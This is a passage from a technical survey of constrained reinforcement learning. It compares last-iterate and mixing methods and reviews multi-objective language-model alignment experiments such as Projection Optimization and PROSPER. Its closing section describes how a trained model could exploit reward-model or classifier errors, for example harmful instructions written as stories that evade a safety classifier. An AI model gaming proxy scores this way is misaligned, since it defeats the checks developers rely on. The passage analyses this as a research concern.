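A low strong violation also makes it reasonable to deploy a single policy from the run. If the strong violation totals V after K episodes, a policy picked at random from the run has an average violation of at most V/K on each constraint. Violations cannot cancel in this average, so few of the policies can have large ones. An ordinary approachability bound does not justify deploying a single policy, as A and B show.

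One can also search the stored policies for one whose estimated costs meet every limit. The two-policy example has no such policy, but neural network policies often randomise their actions, and one of them may be feasible. The search tends to pick policies whose costs were underestimated. If 1,000 equally good policies have estimates with a standard error of 0.01, the one with the best estimate will appear about 0.03 better than it is, so it needs to be tested again on new data.

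Sengupta and colleagues trained policies to decide which storage containers a warehouse should empty into others. In simulation, they found a single policy that met all their constraints, though they note that the theory does not guarantee this. They also prove that, after reformulating the problem, one can with some probability select a single policy whose Lagrangian value is close to the value of the game between policies and multipliers.

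With an ordinary Lagrangian, a policy can reach the value of the game at the optimal multipliers and still violate the constraints. In the earlier example where A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, both policies reach this value exactly, yet each exceeds a limit by 0.3.

### Methods whose final policy has the guarantee

Last-iterate methods aim for a final policy that is nearly optimal and nearly feasible. Its costs still meet the limits only in expectation. In the one-step example, such a policy chooses between the two actions at random with set probabilities, just as the mixture does. However, the user stores only one policy, and in longer tasks, randomising at every step may make costs vary less than the mixture's.

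The ordinary Lagrangian method cannot find this policy by computing best responses. In the example with a reward, the best response is A when the first multiplier is below 1.43 and B when it is above. At 1.43 every mixture of the two has the same value, so computing a best response does not identify the best feasible mixture, which takes A's action with probability 4/7.

Most last-iterate methods solve this by adding a bonus for randomness, equal to τ times the policy's entropy. If w is the probability of A's action and λ the first multiplier, the best response now satisfies

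ln(w / (1 − w)) = (1 − 0.7λ)/τ.

Each multiplier has a single best response, which changes smoothly with the multiplier. With τ = 0.1, a multiplier of 1.39 gives w = 4/7, and an error of 0.01 in the multiplier changes w by only about 0.017. With τ = 0.01, the same error changes w by ten times as much, so the multiplier must move in smaller steps.

#### Regularised primal-dual learning

Müller and colleagues combine the entropy bonus with a penalty on large multipliers. Their algorithm changes the policy a little in each round and updates the multipliers by

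λᵢ ← (1 − ητ)λᵢ + ηuᵢ(π),

keeping each one between zero and a cap. The factor 1 − ητ pulls the multipliers towards zero and damps the oscillations.

This damping introduces an error because the update stops only when the remaining violation equals τλ. In the example, this leaves a violation of about 0.13 for τ = 0.1 and 0.014 for τ = 0.01. A smaller τ reduces the error but slows learning.

Müller and colleagues choose τ proportional to ε² and a step size proportional to ε⁶ to bring the reward loss and the violations below ε. The final policy meets this target after on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ updates, provided that some policy has slack and the algorithm can calculate each policy's value exactly. Halving ε thus multiplies the number of updates by 1,024. The version that learns from samples has the K^0.93 bound on strong regret and violation.

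They tested that version on a random problem with five states, five actions, five steps and one constraint. The ordinary primal-dual algorithm kept oscillating around the limit, while the regularised one settled. Changing the ordinary algorithm's learning rate changed the frequency of the oscillations but not their size. They tuned the settings by hand because the theorem's settings would have taken many episodes to show any benefit.

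#### Decaying safety margins

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, also tighten every constraint by a margin that shrinks over time. In episode t, the violation is at most the positive part of

learning error + regularisation error − margin.

The margin shrinks like t^(−1/6), up to a logarithmic factor, and the two errors shrink at least as fast. With a large enough constant, the margin eventually covers both errors, and later episodes add nothing to the strong violation. The total strong violation over T episodes therefore grows only logarithmically. In earlier work with safety margins, the sum of the margins offset the sum of the errors, which is not enough when slack in one episode cannot cancel a violation in another.

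The margin also lowers the reward per episode, by an amount proportional to the margin times L/ζ, where ζ is the slack. The strong regret grows like T^(5/6). For a fixed target ε, by a separate theorem, the final policy is within order ε of the best reward and violates no constraints after order 1/ε⁴ updates, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The algorithm needs to know the slack to set the cap on the multipliers.

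A "near-constant" violation can still be large, because the analysis allows the largest possible violation in every episode until the margin has shrunk enough, and the number of these episodes grows at least like L⁹. Even for five-step episodes, this is about two million before counting other factors. In experiments with five-step episodes, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 to make it less conservative. The violation stayed near zero, and removing the regularisation brought back severe oscillations. These results support combining margins with regularisation, but they do not test the margins in the theorem.

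#### Augmented Lagrangian methods

Lu and colleagues' augmented Lagrangian method replaces the entropy bonus with a quadratic penalty. Apart from a constant, the policy maximises

R(π) − (β/2) Σᵢ max(uᵢ(π) + λᵢ/β, 0)²,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy for this objective, raises the multiplier of each violated constraint by β/2 times the violation, and repeats.

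In the example, the quadratic penalty gives w a unique best value. With β = 10 and multipliers starting at zero, the first policy exceeds the first limit by 0.143. The multiplier rises to 0.71, and the next policy exceeds the limit by 0.071. The violation keeps halving every round, and the policies approach w = 4/7 without oscillating.

Each round is no longer an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The weight on a violated constraint is λᵢ + βuᵢ(π), so the reward for an action depends on the policy's own expected costs. A standard algorithm that assumes a fixed reward cannot solve this directly, so the method improves the policy by gradient steps and recalculates the reward as it goes.

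For problems with few enough states to list, the final policy has the guarantee after order 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations. The theorem requires every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state, so it does not cover a robot that always starts from its charging station. A similar theorem covers log-linear policies, which compute action probabilities from a weighted sum of features, but it requires an approximation error of order ε¹⁶. When ε = 0.1, ε¹⁶ is 10⁻¹⁶, which is about the limit of double-precision arithmetic.

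#### Dual descent

A later paper by the same group removes the condition on starting states. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, return to the entropy bonus and treat the multipliers as the main unknowns:

1. Find a nearly optimal policy for the current multipliers, including the entropy bonus.
2. Measure its expected costs and use the excesses to update the multipliers.
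3. After the last update, train one policy for the final multipliers and return it.

The final multipliers determine the policy the algorithm returns, so it does not need to store the earlier policies. With a small penalty on the multipliers, it needs on the order of 1/ε² gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors.

Solving the first step accurately each time is cumbersome, so Lu and colleagues also analyse a version that takes only k policy steps per multiplier update, starting from the previous policy. If the first policy is accurate enough, the number of gradient evaluations is of order (1/ε) to the power 2 + 3/2ᵏ. The exponent is 3.5 for one step, 2.75 for two and about 2.4 for three, so a few steps per update give most of the benefit of solving the problem fully. These rates assume slack and exact policy values. For log-linear policies, the approximation error must be of order ε⁴,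 which is much less strict than ε¹⁶.

#### Comparison with mixing

*Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) gives a guarantee for problems with a single constraint and policy classes that can include neural networks. The method needs order 1/ε⁴ samples if the class can represent the required policies. If it cannot, the error stops shrinking at about the sixth root of the class's approximation error, so an approximation error of one in a million could still leave a final error of about 0.1. Lu and colleagues note that the proof also uses a condition that log-linear policies do not meet.

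The table omits logarithms and constants. The units of work differ, so the easiest column to compare is the fourth, which shows how much the work grows when ε is halved.

| Method | Guarantee applies to | Work needed for error ε | Growth when ε halves | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approachability | mixture | 1/ε² rounds | 4 times | feasibility, accurate best responses |
| Regularised primal-dual (Müller and colleagues) | final policy | 1/ε¹⁰ updates | 1,024 times | slack, exact values |
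| Decaying margins (Zuo and colleagues) | final policy, with no violation | 1/ε⁴ updates | 16 times | known slack |
| Augmented Lagrangian (Lu and colleagues) | final policy | 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations | 64 times | any state can be the first, exact values |
| Dual descent, solved accurately (Lu and colleagues) | final policy | 1/ε² gradient evaluations | 4 times | slack, exact values |
| Dual descent, one policy step (Lu and colleagues) | final policy | 1/ε^3.5 gradient evaluations | 11 times | slack, exact values, accurate first policy |
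| General policies (Mondal and Aggarwal) | final policy | 1/ε⁴ samples | 16 times | slack, one constraint, sufficiently rich policy class |

Dual descent has the same dependence on ε as mixing, so a single final policy no longer requires a slower rate in small problems with exact values. But mixing needs no slack, and it works with any algorithm that finds good best responses, even one that returns only deterministic policies. With exponential weights, its number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints, while the number of multiplier updates in the dual-descent analysis grows at least linearly.

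## Experiments in simulated tasks and with language models

Researchers have mostly tested approachability methods on small simulated problems with a few constraints. ApproPO, introduced in 2019, was first tested on a small grid with two constraints. More recent work applies Blackwell's ideas to language models, which developers train to meet several goals at once, such as being helpful and harmless.

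### The Mars rover test

Miryoosefi and colleagues used a small version of the Mars rover grid world, which was earlier used to test RCPO. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right without hitting a rock. An episode ends at the goal, at a rock or after 300 steps. At each step, a random action replaces the agent's choice with 5 percent probability, so even a route that avoids the rocks carries some risk.

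The probability of hitting a rock had to stay below 0.2. The agent also lost a little reward at every step, and its total reward had to be at least −0.17. RCPO, a Lagrangian method, maximised reward subject to the safety limit, while ApproPO only searched for a mixture of policies that met both limits. In a second version, ApproPO also had to meet the diversity constraint described earlier, which RCPO cannot enforce. This constraint allowed a distance of at most 0.12 from uniform visits, which was small enough that ApproPO did not satisfy it by accident.

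Both methods trained their policies with the same actor-critic algorithm and settings, and each used the best of several learning rates for its weights. Over 25 runs, both met the safety limit on average and earned similar rewards after about 8,000 steps in the environment. ApproPO did about as well with the diversity constraint as without it, and its visits were more evenly spread with the constraint.

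Because of its cache, ApproPO needed at most 61 reinforcement learning calls in the 2,000 rounds of any run. This largely resolves the concern about computing time for this task, but a harder task might need new policies much more often.

The worst-case theorem does not explain the good result. To handle the diversity constraint, ApproPO adds a coordinate with the value 20 to every cost vector, which alone makes the regret term at least 20/√2000, or about 0.45. The theorem would therefore allow the mixture to miss the target by 0.45, when the target's radius is only 0.12. The experiment also added momentum to the weight updates, which the proof does not cover.

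The test shows that the method works with an ordinary deep reinforcement learning algorithm and can enforce a requirement that thresholds cannot express. It is weak evidence about whether ApproPO or RCPO is better. The reward floor was set slightly below the reward that RCPO had reached, so ApproPO only had to come close to that reward. One conference reviewer of the paper by Miryoosefi and colleagues objected that there was "only one small domain and one baseline", and added that a mixed policy is inconvenient in practice. The later grid test by Cai and colleagues also had only two constraints.

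### No test with many constraints

Exponential weights should have their largest advantage with hundreds or thousands of constraints, but no experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this.

The nearest experiment is by Eaton and colleagues. Their theory covers millions of overlapping groups, but their experiment has only three, which do not overlap. An agent moves around a small network in which a few nodes have many connections, and nodes are grouped by whether they have few, three or many connections. Each step earns a reward of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 for the current node's group. Without constraints, the agent goes to a well-connected node and stays there.

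The constraints required an average reward of at least 0.04 per step for each group. To meet them, the agent must spend at least 40 percent of its steps in the first group and 20 percent in the second, which leaves at most 40 percent for the third. This lowers the maximum total reward from 0.3 to 0.2 per step. The algorithm met all three constraints after a few rounds and continued to meet them. Raising the minimum made the groups' rewards more equal and reduced the total.

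The experiment used the simpler fictitious-play algorithm. Its quick convergence is encouraging, but with three constraints even a gradient update of the weights would need few rounds. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how any of these methods behave with thousands of constraints.

### Replacing a weighted sum with a target set

In this framework, a language model is a policy for a one-step problem in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to score the preferred responses higher. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' response probabilities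 differ.

The usual way to train for several aims is to add up their scores with fixed weights. For *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to score politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and used the plain average as the reward. They then checked the resulting language model on highly sensitive prompts. If it had failed, they would have raised the weight on safety and continued training. An approachability algorithm makes this kind of adjustment automatically after every round.

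Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, replace the fixed sum with a target set. If z₁, …, z_m are the expected scores, all non-negative, the target contains every score vector for which

(Σ αᵢ zᵢᵖ)^(1/p) ≥ c.

Here the weights αᵢ sum to one, c is the required level, and p is at most 1. With p = 1 the combined score is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values of p penalise imbalance. For example, with two equally weighted aims and c = 0.5, a model with scores (0.5, 0.5) and a model with scores (1, 0) both reach the target when p = 1. When p = 0.5, the first model still has a combined score of 0.5, but the second has only 0.25. As p goes to −∞, every score must be at least c, which is a list of thresholds as in a CMDP.

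The algorithm is a form of Blackwell's projection strategy. In each round, it uses the direction from the average score vector to the target as the weights, and it returns the uniform mixture of all the policies. With perfect knowledge of the scores, the distance to the target after T rounds exceeds the smallest achievable distance by order √(m/T).

Each score in this analysis includes the KL penalty, which is not linear in the policy. The analysis still holds because a mixture's divergence from the original model is at most the average of its members' divergences, so the mixture's penalised scores are at least as high as the averages in the proof.

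The penalty also makes a mixture less necessary. Like the entropy bonus in last-iterate methods, it gives each set of weights a single best policy, which changes smoothly with the weights. One fixed set of weights may then produce a balanced model, but the problem of finding them remains.

Xiong and Singh use this structure to avoid training in every round. They first trained three versions of Llama-2-7B, one each for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. Let πᵢ be the best policy for score i. For weights wᵢ that sum to one, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to the product of the πᵢ, each raised to the power wᵢ. A known decoding method combines the three models in this way while generating text. The practical algorithm ran for seven rounds and averaged the directions instead of the score vectors, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

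For harmlessness and helpfulness with p = 0.5, the method came closer to the target than three alternatives for all five choices of α. With equal weights, its distance from the target was 0.015, compared with 0.103 for a fixed weighted sum using the same decoding method. For harmlessness and humour, the corresponding distances were nearly equal, at 0.720 and 0.723. The comparison favours the method because a fixed weighted sum is not designed to reach the target.

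The results with separate thresholds, the case closest to a CMDP, are mixed. With a minimum of 1.5 for both harmlessness and humour, the method scored (1.097, 1.297). A rival method that directly maximises the lower score got (1.530, 1.146), which has a higher minimum and is closer to the target. With a minimum of 0.5 for harmlessness and helpfulness, the method did better than the rival, but it scored (0.034, 0.497), so harmlessness was still far below the threshold.

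### Back to Blackwell

A target set of scores requires each aim to have a consistent score. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies what to do when one does not. Developers often use a second language model as a judge, and its preferences can be cyclic. For example, it may choose response A over B, B over C, and C over A. Each response then loses to another, so no score can represent these preferences. In the paper's tests, judging each checklist item separately made cycles less common but did not eliminate them.

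They therefore define a good policy through a game. For each prompt, an opponent picks one criterion k and a comparison policy π′, and the judge estimates the probability Pₖ(π beats π′) that the policy's response is better on that criterion. The value of π is the average over prompts of

min over k and π′ of [Pₖ(π beats π′) + β KL(π′, π_ref)].

The second term penalises the opponent for moving away from the reference model π_ref. Without it, the opponent might be strong enough to make every policy look equally bad. The policy with the highest value is called a maximum entropy Blackwell winner.

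Their algorithm, PROSPER, finds this policy without training an opponent. In each round it takes four steps:

1. For each prompt, sample responses from the current model and the reference model, and let the judge compare them on every criterion.
2. Calculate the strongest opponent from a formula. The KL penalty makes it a reweighted version of the reference model, in which responses that often beat the current model count for more.
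3. Find the criterion on which the current model does worst against that opponent. No weighted combination of criteria can give a lower value, because the value is concave in the weights.
4. Use regression to move the model towards responses that do well on that criterion.

ApproPO updates its weights gradually and computes a best-response policy to them in each round. PROSPER reverses these roles by updating the policy gradually and selecting the worst criterion and opponent for it, so it does not have to solve a whole reinforcement learning problem in each round.

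#### Differences from a CMDP

In a CMDP with fixed costs, the opponent has only one move, so the average payoff over the rounds equals the payoff of the final mixture. This equality can fail when the opponent can react. Suppose response A is always better on the first criterion and response B on the second. A learner who knows the opponent's policy can copy it and win half the time on both criteria. But if the learner must commit first and chooses A with probability q, the opponent can play A and use the first criterion, which gives the learner a win probability of q/2, or play B and use the second, which gives (1 − q)/2. The learner can therefore guarantee only 1/4.

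Blackwell's theorem implies that a learner who kept adapting over many rounds could bring its average win probability up to 1/2 on both criteria. A deployed model cannot do this because it is a fixed policy, so Zhang and colleagues use Blackwell's idea of a target set but maximise what a single policy can guarantee.

Unlike a CMDP, the game has no thresholds, only relative win probabilities, so a high value does not mean that any particular harm is rare. The opponent chooses the criterion separately for each prompt, so a very polite answer to one prompt cannot make up for a rude answer to another, whereas a CMDP averages expected costs over all starting states.

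The theorem guarantees that, after T rounds, at least one of the policies found so far has a value within order 1/√T + √(Cε) of the best, but it does not identify which one. Here ε is the squared regression error, and C is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the best policy and the reference model give to the same response. This ratio can be enormous for long responses.

#### Models, baselines and results

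Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open-weight model, and used the larger Qwen3-14B as the judge. Each prompt came from a real conversation and had its own checklist of criteria. The main baseline was reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), which combines the checklist scores into a weighted sum. Zhang and colleagues also tested two simpler versions of PROSPER. One uses a single overall verdict from the judge, and the other always compares the model with the fixed reference model.

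The table shows the results on two chat benchmarks, with GPT-5 mini as the judge. Higher scores are better. The last column corrects for judges' tendency to favour long answers.

| Model | Arena-Hard, 3B | Arena-Hard, 7B | AlpacaEval, 3B | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval, 7B, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.6 | 42.4 | 24.1 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 22.8 | 42.5 | 26.2 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
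| PROSPER, overall verdict | 22.9 | 44.2 | 24.7 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, fixed opponent | 25.1 | 47.6 | 34.8 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 26.0 | 49.2 | 35.8 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

On 500 held-out prompts, the training judge preferred the 7B PROSPER model to the original about three quarters of the time and to the RLCF model about two thirds of the time. The average score on five other benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge and reasoning fell by less than one point for both model sizes.

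Separate criteria clearly helped the smaller model. For the 7B model, they added five points on Arena-Hard but almost nothing on AlpacaEval. An opponent that can react added less, 0.9 to 1.6 points on Arena-Hard and 1.0 to 4.2 on AlpacaEval. This matters for CMDPs because, with a fixed opponent, each win probability is a fixed payoff linear in the policy, much like an expected reward. Most of the improvement over the original model therefore did not require the full game.

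Zhang and colleagues chose one training setting by its results on Arena-Hard, so those scores may be slightly optimistic. The RLCF figures come from their own reimplementation, which scored 17.2 on the length-controlled benchmark. The checkpoint released by RLCF's developers scored 28.1, which is still well below PROSPER.

### Approximate best responses and expensive rounds

Paxton (2026) points out in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* that widely deployed RLHF systems are not built as approachability algorithms. He adds that the classical guarantee does not hold for neural policies, because training them is a non-convex problem and the best responses are only approximate.

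These two obstacles are not equally serious for a constrained problem. Drawing a model at random before each response makes the set of achievable score vectors convex, however complicated the networks are. A mixture of language models also need not take much memory. Li and colleagues trained only small adapters and left the original weights unchanged, so several adapters could share one base model.

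The error in the best response, ε₀ in the bound, is harder to deal with because it is unknown. Fine-tuning usually stops after a limited number of steps, and nobody knows how much better the best model would have scored. A developer who only needs feasibility can check each model's weighted excess instead, but if the check fails repeatedly, the cause may be either inadequate training or infeasible thresholds.

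Estimating the scores adds another source of error. Xiong and Singh estimated each score vector from 100 training samples. If individual scores typically differ from their mean by about 1, the standard error is about 0.1 per score. A developer can reduce this error by sampling more responses, but each round then takes more compute.

Rounds already take a lot of compute. PROSPER ran for only two rounds, which Zhang and colleagues call epochs. For each model, one round took about 2 hours to generate responses and 50 hours to judge them on 16 H100 processors, then 3 hours to train on 8 processors. This comes to 856 processor-hours, 93 percent of them spent on judging.

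With the same compute per round, the 920 rounds in the earlier example with 100 constraints would take almost 800,000 processor-hours. A constrained problem could use reward models instead of pairwise judging, but generation and training alone would still take more than 50,000. Reusing earlier models or combining a few of them during decoding would lower this figure. The language-model experiments, which ran for two and seven rounds, show that these methods can improve a model in practice, but they do not test the convergence rates.

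### A limit on a score is not a limit on harm

Costs in a grid world can be exact because the simulator records whether the agent hit a rock. Language model training seldom measures harm directly, so the constraint applies to a learned score.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), an example of constrained RLHF, fits reward models to human comparisons and subtracts a threshold from each score, just as a CMDP subtracts thresholds from expected costs.

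Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every response's score changes none of the predicted choices, so a threshold of 0.5 has no meaning until the zero point is fixed. Xiong and Singh fix it by assuming that a baseline policy's average score is known. A threshold then sets how much better than the baseline a model must be, rather than how often it may cause harm.

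The score can also be wrong. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) distinguishes a gold reward, which reflects users' preferences perfectly, from the proxy that developers train, which is imperfect because of noisy labels and randomness in training. The estimation error ε₁ in the approachability bound does not include this gap. Sampling a million responses gives a precise average of the proxy but does not reduce the difference between the proxy and harm.

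Suppose a classifier flags harmful responses, and the constraint is that at most 1 percent of responses are flagged. The classifier recognises explicit instructions for a crime but misses the same instructions written as a story. Training could reduce the flagged share to 0.5 percent while 3 percent of responses are harmful stories. The mixture would then satisfy its constraint with slack, and the algorithm would lower the weight on safety.

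Reweighting may make this problem worse. When a score violates its limit, the algorithm gives it more weight, so training pushes the next model harder to improve that score, even by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could exploit systematic errors in their reward model, but they used the same reward model to evaluate the trained policies. We therefore can't tell from the reported gain in safety for their smallest model, from 0.42 to 0.70, whether that model exploited such errors.

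It is better to evaluate with a different judge from the one used in training, as Zhang and colleagues did in their main benchmarks, although two language models may make some of the same mistakes. For a safety limit, the most direct test is for people to examine a fresh random sample of responses from the final mixture and count the harmful ones. If they find none in 300 responses, the true rate is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, provided the examiners recognise the harm and the prompts resemble those in real use.
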